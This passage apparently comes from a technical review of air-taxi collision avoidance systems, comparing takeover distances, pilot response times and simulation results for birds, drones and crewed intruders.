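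Allowing the pilot more time helps only if the intruder appears on the display before it enters the envelope, which depends on the range of the sensors. The largest envelope in the 2025 study was 1,111 metres, and Mossaberi and colleagues caution that the system would have less time to react if real sensors cannot detect birds that far away. The 2022 tilt-rotor would need to detect a bird at 3,298 metres, three times as far.

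The system also ignores birds outside an arc ahead of the aircraft, which affects when a takeover happens. The arc extends 40 degrees to either side of the nose for the caution envelope and 70 degrees for the warning envelope. This is sensible in cruise, because few birds can catch up with an air taxi from behind. But the automated response to a bird is to stop and hover, and a hovering aircraft can be hit from any side.

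Mossaberi and colleagues also recalculate the envelopes for each bird from its horizontal and vertical speed relative to the aircraft. If aircraft and bird are both in level flight, their relative vertical speed is zero, and the warning envelope extends only the aircraft's own height, 2.3 metres, above or below it. A bird cruising ten metres higher triggers no warning. This avoids an unnecessary alert if the bird stays level, but leaves no warning distance if it dives as the aircraft arrives. Under the 2022 formula, the same bird would have been well inside the 84-metre limit.

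### What remains after the response

Neither paper works out how far apart the two end up after the pilot has responded. A simplified calculation, which comes from neither team, gives an idea. Suppose the vectored-thrust aircraft is still at cruise speed and an intruder is flying straight at it, at the same height and on a steady course. When the pilot begins to turn after a response time $t_p$, the distance left is

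$$r = E_2 - V t_p$$

The aircraft then turns at a rate $w$ on a circle of radius $R$, which is its speed divided by its turn rate. The intruder, at speed $v$, draws level with it after a time $t$ that satisfies

$$R \sin(wt) + vt = r$$

By then the aircraft has moved sideways by

$$\text{offset} = R\,(1 - \cos(wt))$$

The turn rate is 3 degrees per second, the standard rate that ACAS Xr also assumes for a horizontal RA. At 77.84 metres per second, the turn has a radius of about 1,487 metres and needs a bank angle of about 23 degrees. The intruder flies at 20 metres per second. The calculation uses a response time of 2.05 seconds for a prompt pilot.

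| Response time (s) | Offset after takeover at 1,363 m (m) | Offset after takeover at 503 m (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 445 | 55 |
| 1 | 375 | 35 |
| 2.05 | 310 | 20 |
| 3 | 260 | 9 |
| 5 | 170 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 75 | collision before the turn |
| 10 | 30 | collision before the turn |
| 12.5 | 4 | collision before the turn |

These distances are measured between the centres of the aircraft and the intruder, so an offset of 4 metres is a collision for an aircraft 14 metres wide. They also slightly overstate the separation for longer turns, because the aircraft is moving away sideways and the closest point of approach (CPA) comes slightly before the intruder draws level. The separation at the CPA is about 275 metres instead of 310 for the 2.05-second response, and about 160 instead of 170 for the 5-second one.

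The early seconds of delay remove the most separation in metres. With the 2022 takeover distance, the first second removes about 70 metres, the fifth about 40 and the twelfth only 10. This is because the sideways distance grows roughly with the square of the time spent turning, so a delay at the start cuts off the end of the turn, when the aircraft is moving sideways fastest. The late seconds remove a larger proportion of the remaining separation, and the twelfth removes more than half of it.

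A pilot who takes over at 1,363 metres and responds in five seconds passes just outside 500 feet (152 metres), the horizontal limit of a near midair collision (NMAC), but a pilot who takes six seconds passes inside it. From 503 metres, even an instant turn leaves about 55 metres of separation. That is an NMAC with a drone or another aircraft, but the limit is too strict for birds, and 55 metres is a comfortable distance from one.

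### The missing term

The two bottom-line cases, 12.5 seconds from 1,363 metres and 5 seconds from 503 metres, both fail because the pilot takes exactly as long as the designers allowed, and by then the intruder has reached the edge of the collision envelope. The takeover distance is the collision envelope plus the distance covered during the allowed response time, so when the aircraft starts to turn, the distance left is $E_1$, which is 140 metres in the 2022 version and 14 metres in the 2025 version. At 97.84 metres per second, that is 1.4 seconds or 0.14 seconds. Panchal and colleagues define the collision envelope so that an intruder that enters it is expected to hit.

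The formulas leave out the time the manoeuvre takes. Panchal and colleagues want the aircraft to move at least one wingspan off the line. Turning at 3 degrees per second, it takes about 2.6 seconds to move 14 metres, and the gap closes by another 256 metres in that time. If that distance replaces $E_1$, a pilot who needs 12.5 seconds would have to take over at about 1,480 metres, one who needs 5 seconds at about 745, and one who needs 6.4 seconds because they still have to decide which way to turn at about 880. The 2022 distance is therefore around 120 metres too short under its own assumption, and the 2025 distance is around 240 metres too short, which is nearly half the distance it allows.

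A harder turn helps only if the pilot responds in time. UAM-CAS permits the pilot to exceed normal limits in the emergency manoeuvre. If the aircraft banked at 45 degrees, it would turn at about 7 degrees per second, and a pilot who responded in 2.05 seconds from 503 metres would get about 48 metres of offset instead of 20. A pilot who took 5 seconds would still hit the intruder, because the remaining 0.14 seconds would be too short for any turn.

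The same limit applies to changing height. The aircraft in the study by Smith and colleagues climbed and descended at 1,000 feet per minute, or about 5 metres per second. If the vectored-thrust aircraft could do that, a 5-second response from 1,363 metres would leave nearly nine seconds to manoeuvre, enough to change height by about 45 metres. That is more than the 100 feet (about 30 metres) that define an NMAC vertically. At the 1.7 metres per second that Panchal and colleagues assumed, the height change would be 15 metres. From 503 metres, a prompt pilot could change height by about 16 metres at the faster rate and 5 metres at the slower one.

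Except in the 12.5-second case, where the Navy's figures already include two seconds of aircraft lag, these figures are somewhat optimistic. The calculation assumes that the aircraft reaches its full rate of turn immediately, but a real aircraft has to bank first. If it takes two seconds to reach 23 degrees of bank, the effect is about the same as one more second of delay, and the prompt pilot's 20 metres shrink to about 10. If the intruder swerves, the offset could be larger or smaller.

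The calculation can also overstate the distance lost to delay, because the automation may have slowed the aircraft before the takeover. If a bird approaches a hovering aircraft at 20 metres per second, each second of delay uses up 20 metres rather than 98. But the envelopes also shrink when they are recalculated for that speed. The 2025 takeover distance becomes 114 metres, and a 5-second response still leaves only 14 metres.

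A single response time also leaves out the variation between pilots. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, argues that validation studies have taken only limited account of how much pilots' performance varies. Suppose, using the table above, that half of all pilots respond in 2 seconds and the other half in 8. From 1,363 metres, their average of 5 seconds corresponds to an offset of 170 metres, but the quick half pass at more than 300 metres and the slow half at about 75. From 503 metres, the quick half miss by 20 metres and the slow half collide, so a designer who used only the average would not know which pilots were safe.

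### Alerts set by time

ACAS Xr chooses the type of alert from the predicted time to the CPA and the predicted separation there. According to Smith and colleagues, a detect and avoid (DAA) alert comes about 90 seconds before the CPA, and an RA about 30 seconds before. Other published figures are about 100 seconds for the DAA alert and 60 for the RA. The 30-second figure fits the logic of the system better, because an RA is meant to prevent an NMAC once the aircraft can no longer stay well clear. The time threshold for well clear is 35 seconds, so an RA at 60 seconds would often come while the aircraft could still stay well clear.

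That 35-second threshold uses modified tau because plain tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, works badly when the closing speed is low. Two aircraft flying almost side by side, 300 metres apart and closing at one metre per second, have a tau of 300 seconds, which looks safe even though a small turn by either could quickly bring them together. Modified tau avoids this because it is set to zero within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of the ownship.

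The two approaches are easy to compare at the closing speed of the vectored-thrust example.

| Trigger | Time before a head-on collision (s) | Distance at 97.84 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xr, DAA alert | about 90 | 8.8 km |
| Loss of well clear (modified tau of 35 s) | 39 | 3.8 km |
| ACAS Xr, RA | about 30 | 2.9 km |
| UAM-CAS 2022, automation acts | 29 | 2.9 km |
| UAM-CAS 2022, pilot takes over | 14 | 1.4 km |
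| UAM-CAS 2025, automation acts | 10 | 1.0 km |
| UAM-CAS 2025, pilot takes over | 5 | 0.5 km |

When the UAM-CAS automation first detects an intruder, an aircraft with ACAS Xr would already have lost well clear, and its pilot would be receiving an order to manoeuvre. With 30 seconds of warning, a pilot has time for a 5-second response. A turn at 3 degrees per second would take the ownship through 90 degrees, and about 1.5 kilometres off its original line, before the intruder drew level. The UAM-CAS pilot gets 15 seconds of warning in the 2022 version and 5 seconds in the 2025 version.

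The longer times would not necessarily suit UAM-CAS, because the intruders in the study by Smith and colleagues were modelled on a Cessna, an aeroplane that radar or a transponder can reveal many kilometres away. Few birds or small drones will be visible at 8.8 kilometres, or at 2.9, and their course at that range is a poor guide to where they will be 90 seconds later. UAM-CAS uses short distances partly because an air taxi's detection range is limited. But at those distances the pilot's response takes up most of the time available, which weakens the argument for giving a human the last manoeuvre.

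Fixed distances also have a weakness, because the time they give the pilot depends on how fast the intruder is closing. The 2022 paper and the 2023 simulation both set the radii by aircraft type, and the 2022 paper bases them on an intruder flying at 20 metres per second. If the vectored-thrust aircraft is hovering when a bird crosses the 1,363-metre line at that speed, the pilot takes over 68 seconds before the bird arrives, which is probably far too early. If the aircraft is cruising and meets a light aeroplane flying at 160 knots, the faster of the two intruder speeds in the NASA study, the pilot has 8.5 seconds from the same line, and one who needs 12.5 seconds will not have time to turn.

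Mossaberi and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the distances for each bird, which in effect turns them into time thresholds. But that brings back the problem modified tau was designed to solve, because their formula's fixed minimum is one aircraft width, 14 metres, compared with 1,219 metres for modified tau. If a gull is gliding in place near a hovering air taxi, with a relative speed of 2 metres per second, its warning envelope is 24 metres, so it can stay 25 metres away without triggering a takeover. If it then turns toward the aircraft at 20 metres per second, it arrives in about a second, before the pilot could move the controls.

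## What unpredictable intruders change

A takeover distance based on closing speed is right only if the intruder keeps the course and speed it had when the alert sounded. Birds often change course, and so do drones whose operators have not noticed the air taxi. Two studies, neither with a human pilot, have tested UAM-CAS against such intruders in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. In 2023 Panchal and colleagues scripted a small set of encounters by hand, and in 2025 Mossaberi and colleagues replaced the scripts with radar recordings of birds.

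### Fourteen scripted encounters

In the 2023 simulation, each flight follows the Munich route from the airport to the central station and meets one intruder. Panchal and colleagues represented a vectored-thrust air taxi by changing the cruise speed, cruise height and rate of climb in BlueSky's model of the EC135, a light helicopter. Every intruder follows a prepared track and does not react to the air taxi, as a frightened bird or a drone operator might. "Unpredictable" therefore means only that the intruder keeps closing in after the automation has begun to avoid it.

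Ten of the 14 encounters form matched pairs, with the same kind of intruder coming from the same direction at the same place. The automated manoeuvre is enough when the intruder is predictable, but an unpredictable intruder reaches the warning envelope, and a scripted pilot manoeuvre follows. The table gives the delay in flight for each pair.

| Encounter | Delay with a predictable intruder (s) | Delay with an unpredictable intruder (s) |
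|---|---|---|
| Drone from the right | 531 | 513 |
| Drone from the left | 1 | 3 |
| Drone head-on | 29 | 62 |
| Drone ahead, flying the same way | 64 | 60 |
| Bird head-on | 32 | 38 |

The unpredictable intruders came closer to the air taxi than the predictable ones because they kept approaching until the simulated pilot took over at the warning envelope. This difference was partly built into the study, since the predictable intruders were the ones that never triggered a takeover. The more informative result is that the scripted pilot manoeuvre then resolved the conflict with all seven unpredictable drones.

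How much separation UAM-CAS added is harder to tell. The 2023 paper reports a "significant drop in CPA" of up to 98% with the system, and its conclusion gives a reduction of up to 72%, which would mean that the system brought aircraft closer to the intruders. But the paper also states that the CPA increased for all four aircraft types, and the journal version, *Evaluation of collision detection and avoidance methods for urban air mobility* (2025), reports that separation "increased substantially". The percentages probably describe how much smaller the distance was without the system. If so, UAM-CAS multiplied the separation by 50 in the 98% case and by about 3.6 in the 72% case. Both are best cases, and neither shows whether the final distance was safe, because an increase from 1 metre to 50 and one from 20 metres to 1,000 both come out as 98%.

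The system did not increase separation from the unpredictable bird in the last pair (scenario 10). The study's only other unpredictable bird, in scenario 14, is of the same kind and at the same place, and the manoeuvres are the same, but this bird hits the aircraft. Panchal and colleagues included the collision deliberately to show how the system could fail.

The automated response to birds may explain part of this. Descending from the cruise height of 1,000 feet to 800 feet takes 36 seconds at the assumed 1.7 metres per second and puts the aircraft 61 metres below its original path. That is enough separation if the bird holds its height, but not if the bird also descends.

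Scenario 3 casts doubt on the comparison between flights with and without UAM-CAS. In it, a drone comes from the left, the automation flies straight on because the air taxi has right of way, and the pilot never acts. The air taxi should follow the same path in both runs, yet the paper counts this scenario among those that improved. Perhaps the drone gave way in only one run, in which case the script produced the improvement.

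Unpredictable behaviour added at most 33 seconds to the delay, and in two of the five pairs the delay was slightly shorter. Hovering delayed the flight far more. The air taxi stopped for the drone from the right, which lingered, and the wait lasted almost nine minutes on a flight that Panchal and colleagues calculated at about eleven and a half minutes. With the unpredictable drone, the wait was 18 seconds shorter, probably because the pilot's left turn ended the hover.

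The average delay over all 14 encounters was 107 seconds, and Panchal and colleagues conclude that current batteries can cope with the diversions. Without the two drones from the right, the average is only 38 seconds. The nine-minute hover would worry an operator most because of the energy it uses. Panchal and colleagues suggest reassessing after a set time and turning away instead of continuing to wait. Multicopters had the longest delays of the four aircraft types and tilt-rotors the shortest, which they attribute to multicopters hovering when a drone comes head-on.

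### Real bird tracks

For the 2025 study, Mossaberi and colleagues used recordings from a bird radar at Leeuwarden Air Base in the Netherlands. They chose the driest week of each month of 2023, but replaced rainy July with a second week of June, which gave 84 days. They took the 6.6 km route from Eindhoven's airport to its central station and moved it on the map to run close to the radar. Each of the four aircraft types shuttled along this route for 24 hours on each day, once with UAM-CAS and once without, for a total of 672 runs.

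| Birds entering | Without UAM-CAS | With UAM-CAS | Average change in rate per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision envelope (counted as strikes) | 412 | 143 | −62% |
| Warning envelope (pilot should take over) | 30,413 | 10,858 | −61% |
| Caution envelope (automation acts) | 82,753 | 81,177 | +10% |

The last column averages the rates for the four aircraft types, so it does not match the totals exactly. The rise in caution entries is probably an artefact. The automated manoeuvre stops the aircraft where there are birds, and the recorded birds fly on as if the aircraft were not there, whereas real birds would probably scatter. The strike counts are too high for the same reason. An earlier simulation by Metz, one of the study's co-authors, overestimated bird strikes threefold, partly because its birds did not react either.

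Only the relative change is therefore useful, and a drop from 412 strikes to 143 is much too large to be chance. To check realism, Mossaberi and colleagues compared the simulated strikes in each month with the air base's records from 2000 to 2022 and found a correlation of 0.36, which they call moderate. With eleven months to compare, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

The average delay was about 15 seconds per flight, of which 14.4 were spent waiting on the ground and 1.25 in the air. About 1% of flights were delayed by more than 100 seconds, mostly around dawn and dusk, when birds are most active. Strikes were also most frequent at those times, so reducing delays by making the system less sensitive would be risky.

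Three of the four aircraft types averaged well below their cruise speeds. By Mossaberi and colleagues' figures, only the multicopter stayed close to its cruise speed for nearly the whole route, averaging about 23 metres per second against a cruise speed of 48 knots (25 metres per second). The tilt-rotor cruises at 174 knots (90 metres per second) but averaged only 27 metres per second, and the other two types were about as slow. At those averages, none of the three can have spent more than about 40% of its flight time at full cruise speed. The study therefore contains relatively little fast cruise, when a pilot has the least time to react.

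UAM-CAS reduced the number of birds that got past the automation, cutting the share of caution entries that became warning entries from 37% to 13%. The remaining warning entries were about as likely to end in a strike, at one in 76 with the system and one in 74 without it. Pilots would therefore take over less often, but each takeover would carry about the same risk.

The system also ignored much of the birds' movement. Mossaberi and colleagues excluded radar readings with excessive speeds, which made up 44.62% of all readings. Almost 98% of birds had at least one such reading, although only 0.31% were over the limits throughout. The paper describes these readings as dives and other erratic flight. Because so many readings are over the limits, some are probably errors in the radar's speed estimates, and excluding those errors makes the tracks more realistic.

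Leaving out the real dives is more of a problem. Of the 143 remaining strikes, 39 came from birds that the system ignored because of their speed. Strikes by these birds still fell by 49%, compared with 66% for birds within the limits. The aircraft had probably already reacted to the same bird when it was flying more slowly, or to another bird nearby. But the other 104 came from birds flying at ordinary speeds, so a better response to fast birds would address only about a quarter of the remaining strikes.

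### The missing pilot

The 2025 simulation did not include the pilot in most takeovers. It assumed success in the rest, where a bird appeared within ten seconds of the aircraft resuming its route. The paper is inconsistent about whether the bird had to enter the caution envelope or the warning envelope in that time.

Assuming success hides some strikes, while leaving the pilot out may add strikes that a real pilot would have prevented. Mossaberi and colleagues call the 62% reduction an upper bound because the simulation also assumed that the aircraft detects every bird instantly. That reading is probably safer, but the figure isn't strictly a bound, since a good pilot could have achieved a larger reduction.

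Pilot takeovers could also cause strikes. With UAM-CAS active, 10,715 warning entries ended without a strike, even though nobody took over in most of them. Suppose pilots took over every time and prevented half of the 143 strikes. If they also steered into a bird in just 1% of the harmless cases, they would cause about 107 new strikes and prevent about 72. A rate of 1% is plausible for a pilot who cannot see the bird, because the strike rate without a takeover was 1.3%. The rate for real pilots might be much lower, but a simulation without pilots cannot measure it.

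Neither study can show how long a person takes to respond after watching the automation fail, how often that person turns the wrong way, or whether they take over too early. In the 2023 study the pilot always makes the prescribed manoeuvre, but real pilots are less consistent. Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz (2018), in *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cite research that found only 13% of pilots' responses matched the pilot model used to develop TCAS. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, argue that the choice of pilot model can decide the result of an evaluation of ACAS Xu.

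### Why straight-line prediction fails

Many avoidance systems predict where the intruder will pass instead of waiting for it to cross a fixed distance. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, describe the usual method, which extends both aircraft's present velocities in a straight line. Let $x$ be the intruder's position relative to the ownship, and $V$ the ownship's velocity minus the intruder's. The time to the CPA and the separation there are then

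$$t_{CPA} = \frac{V \cdot x}{|V|^2}, \qquad d_{CPA} = |x - V\,t_{CPA}|$$

The system reports a conflict if $d_{CPA}$ is smaller than the radius of a protected zone and the intruder would enter that zone within a set look-ahead time.

Suppose an air taxi is cruising at 77.84 metres per second and a bird is 1,000 metres ahead and 200 metres to the left, flying the opposite way at 20 metres per second. The formulas predict that the bird will pass 200 metres away in about ten seconds, outside the 152-metre (500-foot) threshold for a near midair collision (NMAC). If the bird now turns 30 degrees toward the aircraft's path, the predicted distance falls to 94 metres, even though the first prediction used the bird's exact position and speed.

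A system that recalculates every second will detect the turn, but with less time left to respond. Modified Voltage Potential, one of the two avoidance methods that Rahman and colleagues compare, essentially divides the missing separation by the time left to find how fast the ownship must move sideways. In the example, the ownship needs 58 more metres of separation and has 10.6 seconds, so it must move sideways at about 5.5 metres per second. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the required speed rises to more than 10 metres per second.

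Predicting further ahead gives the pilot more time but magnifies errors in the bird's estimated velocity. An error of 3 metres per second puts the predicted position off by 30 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after thirty. Rahman and colleagues point out that airliners keep about 5 nautical miles apart, while small drones typically need only 50 to 200 metres, so the same error matters much more to a drone. They found that the probability of detecting a conflict falls below 50% when the intruder is due to enter the protected zone exactly at the end of the look-ahead time. Later recalculations give the system more chances to detect the conflict.

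The simulations include only measurement errors, and only for drones that broadcast their positions. A bird that the ownship has to track with its own sensors would probably be harder to measure, and its changes of course would add to the uncertainty.

The study also bears on how large an avoidance manoeuvre should be. Modified Voltage Potential pushes the aircraft outward to increase the distance at the CPA, while Velocity Obstacle makes the smallest change of velocity that clears the protected zone. Rahman and colleagues found that Modified Voltage Potential prevented more intrusions, especially at low relative speeds. A manoeuvre that only just clears the zone leaves no room for error, which should also matter when an intruder changes course, although the study did not test this.

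A larger manoeuvre takes time, however, and a bird may at first move sideways faster than an air taxi. The next table uses a simplified calculation of the aircraft's sideways movement that is not from any of these studies. It assumes that the air taxi turns at 3 degrees per second and that the bird immediately turns to fly at right angles to the aircraft's original path.

| Time since the turn began (s) | Air taxi has moved sideways (m) | Bird has moved sideways (m) |
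|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13 | 50 |
| 5 | 51 | 100 |
| 10 | 199 | 200 |
| 15 | 436 | 300 |

A bird that goes the same way as the aircraft can cancel out the whole manoeuvre for about the first ten seconds. The 2025 takeover distance of 503 metres leaves the pilot five or six seconds, all within that period. The 2022 distance of 1,363 metres leaves about 14 seconds, so a prompt pilot could outrun the bird. The danger is that a bird trying to escape happens to pick the same side as the pilot, who cannot know which side it will pick.

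UAM-CAS partly avoids the prediction problem by reacting to anything that comes near, without predicting whether a bird's path will cross the aircraft's, so a change of course cannot mislead it in that respect. This causes a great many unnecessary manoeuvres, since without the system only about one in 200 birds that entered the caution envelope hit the aircraft. Steering around the bird's predicted track, as Mossaberi and colleagues suggest, would help with a fast bird on a steady course, but the more the system relies on that prediction, the more exposed it is to a bird that turns.

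### When only one side avoids

When two aircraft avoid each other, each makes up for some of the other's delay. Suppose a drone meets an air taxi head-on and moves aside at 10 metres per second. In five seconds it moves 50 metres. A standard turn moves the air taxi just as far in that time, so together they create twice the separation. If the drone does nothing, the air taxi has to create all the separation itself, and the drone can't make up for the air taxi failing to act. If each aircraft independently failed to act in one encounter in ten, both would fail in only one in a hundred, compared with one in ten if the drone never acts.

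Musavi and colleagues simulated 188 crewed aircraft and three large drones over Colorado, using real traffic positions from a day in 2015, to compare ways of dividing responsibility for avoiding conflicts. In one version only the pilots of the crewed aircraft avoided conflicts, in another only the drones did, and in a third both did. Separation violations were fewest when both did, with either of the two drone avoidance algorithms tested. Each type of aircraft also strayed less from its route when responsibility was shared than when it avoided conflicts alone.

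These were en-route flights, and a violation meant coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, so the numbers do not apply to an air taxi avoiding a gull. The pilots were also computer models. But the reason for the result applies generally. When both parties try to avoid each other, the second adds separation and compensates for the first's mistakes.

Two aircraft can share avoidance only if their manoeuvres fit together. In a separate test of 5,000 random encounters between two crewed aircraft, Musavi and colleagues gave each simulated pilot a fixed belief about the other. The simplest pilot flies straight on. A level-1 pilot assumes that the other will fly straight on and manoeuvres to avoid it, and a level-2 pilot assumes that the other is level-1. Separation violations occurred in 11.9% of encounters when one pilot was right about the other, and in 41.2% when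 both were at the same level and so both wrong.

Excluding those encounters that no manoeuvre could have resolved from the start, the rates were about 2% and 11%. The 11% fell to 2.6% when the simulated pilots could change their assumption after seeing that the conflict persisted. Revising a wrong guess was almost as effective as guessing right, but pilots need time to watch what the other aircraft does. UAM-CAS leaves them very little time, because the pilot takes over when the first guess, for example that a drone from the left will give way, has already failed and only seconds remain.

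Aircraft could avoid much of this guesswork by radioing their plans to each other. Existing broadcasts such as Remote ID, which drones use to identify themselves, were not designed to carry detailed plans. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, built and flew a system in which drones regularly send each other their position and their plans for the next few seconds. They can also propose, accept and cancel arrangements, such as which of them will yield. A drone can then learn of a neighbour's turn before it starts, which it could not do by extrapolating the neighbour's current course.

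The arrangements expire quickly, so a drone that loses contact does not keep relying on an old one. Sabet found that the system supported separation at low to moderate traffic densities but fell back on more cautious behaviour as traffic grew and radio conditions worsened. It also works best when neighbouring aircraft take part. Sabet lists uncooperative aircraft among the disturbances that can invalidate a plan made before take-off. Drones without the radio are still such disturbances, as are birds, so the air taxi's own sensors and manoeuvres must provide all the separation from them.

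## Manual against automatic avoidance in a simulated air taxi

Neither simulation of UAM-CAS included a human pilot, but NASA's simulator study of ACAS Xr did. The 2.05-second response time used for a prompt pilot in the earlier calculations comes from that study. Smith and colleagues examined whether it matters who flies an avoidance manoeuvre once the system has chosen it. In some encounters the pilot flew it by hand, and in others the aircraft flew it while the pilot watched and could step in.

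### Three ways to handle the same conflict

The 12 volunteers were licensed helicopter pilots, on average 56 years old with about 1,500 civilian hours in helicopters. In a fixed-base (non-moving) simulator, they flew a lift-plus-cruise eVTOL aircraft at 120 knots over the San Francisco Bay Area. Every intruder was a simulated Cessna flying at 100 or 160 knots. Each encounter lasted about five minutes and began with the autopilot on and the two aircraft on a collision course. There was no other traffic, no wind and no air traffic controller. The simulator did not show the Cessna in the view outside, so pilots could follow it only on the display.

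Each pilot flew ten encounters in each of three conditions, which makes 120 encounters per condition:

- In the manual condition, pilots ignored the early detect and avoid (DAA) alerts, waited for the resolution advisory (RA) and flew it by hand.
- In the automatic condition, the aircraft began to fly the RA within one second, and afterwards returned to its route by itself. The pilot could take over at any time by moving the control stick, and could hand the RA back by pressing a button.
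- In the early-alert condition, pilots switched off the autopilot and manoeuvred as soon as a DAA alert called for action. If an RA followed anyway, they flew it by hand.

Smith and colleagues varied the order of the first two conditions between pilots but always put early alerts last, to avoid confusion about which alerts to obey. Each pilot had already practised on 20 encounters before the third condition, which may have slightly improved its results.

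| | Manual RA | Automatic RA | Early DAA alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alert to manoeuvre (s) | 2.05 | 1 or less | 3.87 |
| Encounters that lost well clear, of 120 | 65 | 68 | 9 |
| Severe losses of well clear | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Near midair collisions (NMACs) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average turn (degrees) | 95 | 83 | 70 |
| Average change of height (feet) | 606 | 631 | 526 |
| RAs that pilots refused | 8 | 9 | 3 |

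Pilots were nearly as quick as the automation. On average, they began a turn after 1.39 seconds and a climb or descent after 2.71 seconds. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to habit and cockpit layout. Two-thirds of the RAs commanded only a turn, so pilots came to expect one, and the instruction to climb or descend appeared on a different display from the traffic. When an RA commanded both, pilots turned after about 1.5 seconds and changed height two seconds later.

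The pilots lost well clear in 54% of the manual encounters and nearly 57% of the automatic ones. Both figures mostly reflect the instructions, because pilots had to wait for the RA, which often comes after the aircraft have lost well clear. With early alerts the rate fell to 7.5%, and in 97 of the 120 encounters the system never issued an RA. (The paper's discussion gives 9%, probably by mistaking the nine encounters for a percentage.)

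A severe loss leaves out the time condition and counts only intruders that came within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. This horizontal limit is still eight times that of an NMAC. No NMACs occurred in the 120 encounters, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. A study of this size could not have detected even a large difference in NMACs between manual and automatic flying.

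Pilots who flew the resolution advisory (RA) by hand turned 12 degrees further than the automation did. ACAS Xr keeps moving the target heading during the turn, so the aircraft keeps turning until the conflict is over. On average, the first target was about 64 degrees from the original heading and the last was about 111. The automation turned at the standard 3 degrees per second. Pilots turned faster and received more updates, so they turned further, but the conflict ended four seconds sooner. Some said they preferred to turn hard. The standard rate was also hard to hold because the stick was sensitive and set the bank angle instead of the rate of turn.

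### When pilots overrode the system

The automatic condition most resembles the UAM-CAS handover, because the pilot watches the aircraft avoid an intruder and then must decide whether to step in. Pilots took over from the automatic RA in 8 of the 120 encounters, most often because the aircraft was descending too close to the ground.

In those cases the pilot could see the ground through the window, while the version of ACAS Xr in the simulator had no data on terrain or obstacles. Smith and Rorie (2024), in *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr*, write that this gap led pilots to distrust the system. This is fairly easy to fix, because ACAS Xr can use terrain data and can withhold "descend" RAs near the ground. Each of these fixes removes one reason for a pilot to intervene.

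Smith and colleagues also counted every RA that a pilot deliberately disobeyed, whoever was flying. There were 20:

- In ten cases, pilots thought they were too close to the ground, so they levelled out or climbed slightly while the system still called for a descent.
- In three, pilots ignored a turn that continued after they thought they had turned enough.
- In three, they climbed or descended instead of turning. Some of these turns would have taken the aircraft the same way as the intruder and prolonged the encounter.
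- In two, they went back to their course before the RA had ended.
- In two, they ignored a climb or descent that the system had added to a turn.

The paper reports a refusal rate of 7.6% (20 of 263 RAs). But the 263 RAs come only from the manual and automatic conditions, whereas three of the 20 refusals came from the early-alert condition. Without those three, the rate is 6.5%, or about one RA in 15.

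Pilots refused the RA almost exactly as often when the aircraft flew it automatically as when they flew it themselves. This is mildly reassuring, because one worry about automation is that a pilot who only watches will let a bad manoeuvre continue, but these pilots had nothing else to watch.

None of the 20 refusals resembles the takeover that UAM-CAS depends on, in which the intruder keeps closing even after the automation has manoeuvred. Pilots overruled the system because of the ground, or because they thought a manoeuvre was longer or clumsier than necessary. Smith and colleagues also timed only the responses to alerts, not how long a pilot took to notice that an automatic manoeuvre was going wrong and take the controls, which a UAM-CAS designer would need to know.

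### The way back to the route

Pilots interrupted the automatic return to course in 14 encounters and the avoidance itself in 8. ACAS Xr indicates when a conflict is over but not whether the return path is clear, so Smith and colleagues wrote a simple rule for the return. Five seconds after the system had indicated that the conflict was over and all the warning bands had gone from the display, the autopilot took control and headed for the next waypoint.

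The autopilot sometimes chose a poor direction for the return turn. After a right turn, for example, it might keep turning right through a full circle. At 120 knots and 3 degrees per second, that circle takes two minutes and is about 2.4 kilometres across, and in some encounters it pointed the aircraft back at the intruder it had just avoided. Most of the pilots who interrupted the return did so to prevent this.

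Pilots made a similar mistake. All four severe losses of well clear in the study happened because a pilot tried to return to course too early. One happened in the automatic condition, where the aircraft would have flown the return itself, so that pilot had presumably taken over. An aircraft flying at right angles to its route at 120 knots moves about 62 metres further from the route every second, and it loses that distance just as quickly if it turns round while the intruder is still approaching.

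The closest encounters in the study therefore came after the avoidance had begun to work, and a pilot's decision caused them. Four cases are too few to compare people with the simple automatic rule, but they suggest that a safety case for pilot takeover should also cover the period after the intruder starts to move away. Panchal and colleagues have the pilot plan the return and check the aircraft straight after the emergency manoeuvre, when the temptation to get back on the route is strong.

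The pilots rated the automatic return as less effective than the automatic RA (3.6 against 4.0 on a five-point scale). Seven of the 12 preferred the automatic condition to the manual one.

### Why two seconds is a lower bound

Smith and colleagues call their figures "the fastest RA response times you can reasonably expect" with those controls. Before the measurements, every pilot had an hour of instruction and four practice sessions of about 20 minutes each. In the manual and automatic conditions, the pilots knew that each encounter was meant to produce an RA, and the next encounter always came within a few minutes.

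Pilots in the manual condition also had a long warning. They were told to ignore the DAA alerts, but the alerts still appeared roughly a minute before the RA, so a pilot could watch the Cessna approach on the display with one hand near the stick. By comparison, UAM-CAS gives the pilot at most 15.5 seconds between the first alert and the takeover for a head-on intruder in cruise.

Some pilots were also slower than the average. Smith and colleagues give a standard error of 0.21 seconds. If they calculated it across the 12 pilots, a typical pilot's own average differed from the group's by about 0.7 seconds, and a few pilots would have needed more than three seconds, even under these favourable conditions.

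### Equal results with time to spare

The manual and automatic conditions produced almost the same losses of separation, but the RA came so early that response time hardly mattered. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that pilots are as good as automation at the last manoeuvre. A simplified calculation, not from the study, shows how much time the pilots had to spare. Suppose a Cessna flies straight at the air taxi on a steady course, the RA sounds 30 seconds before they would collide, and the air taxi turns at 3 degrees per second.

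| Response time (s) | Sideways distance by the time they would have collided (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 (automation) | 1,120 |
| 2.05 (average pilot) | 1,050 |
| 5 (ACAS Xr assumption) | 870 |
| 10 | 590 |
| 15 | 350 |
| 20 | 160 |

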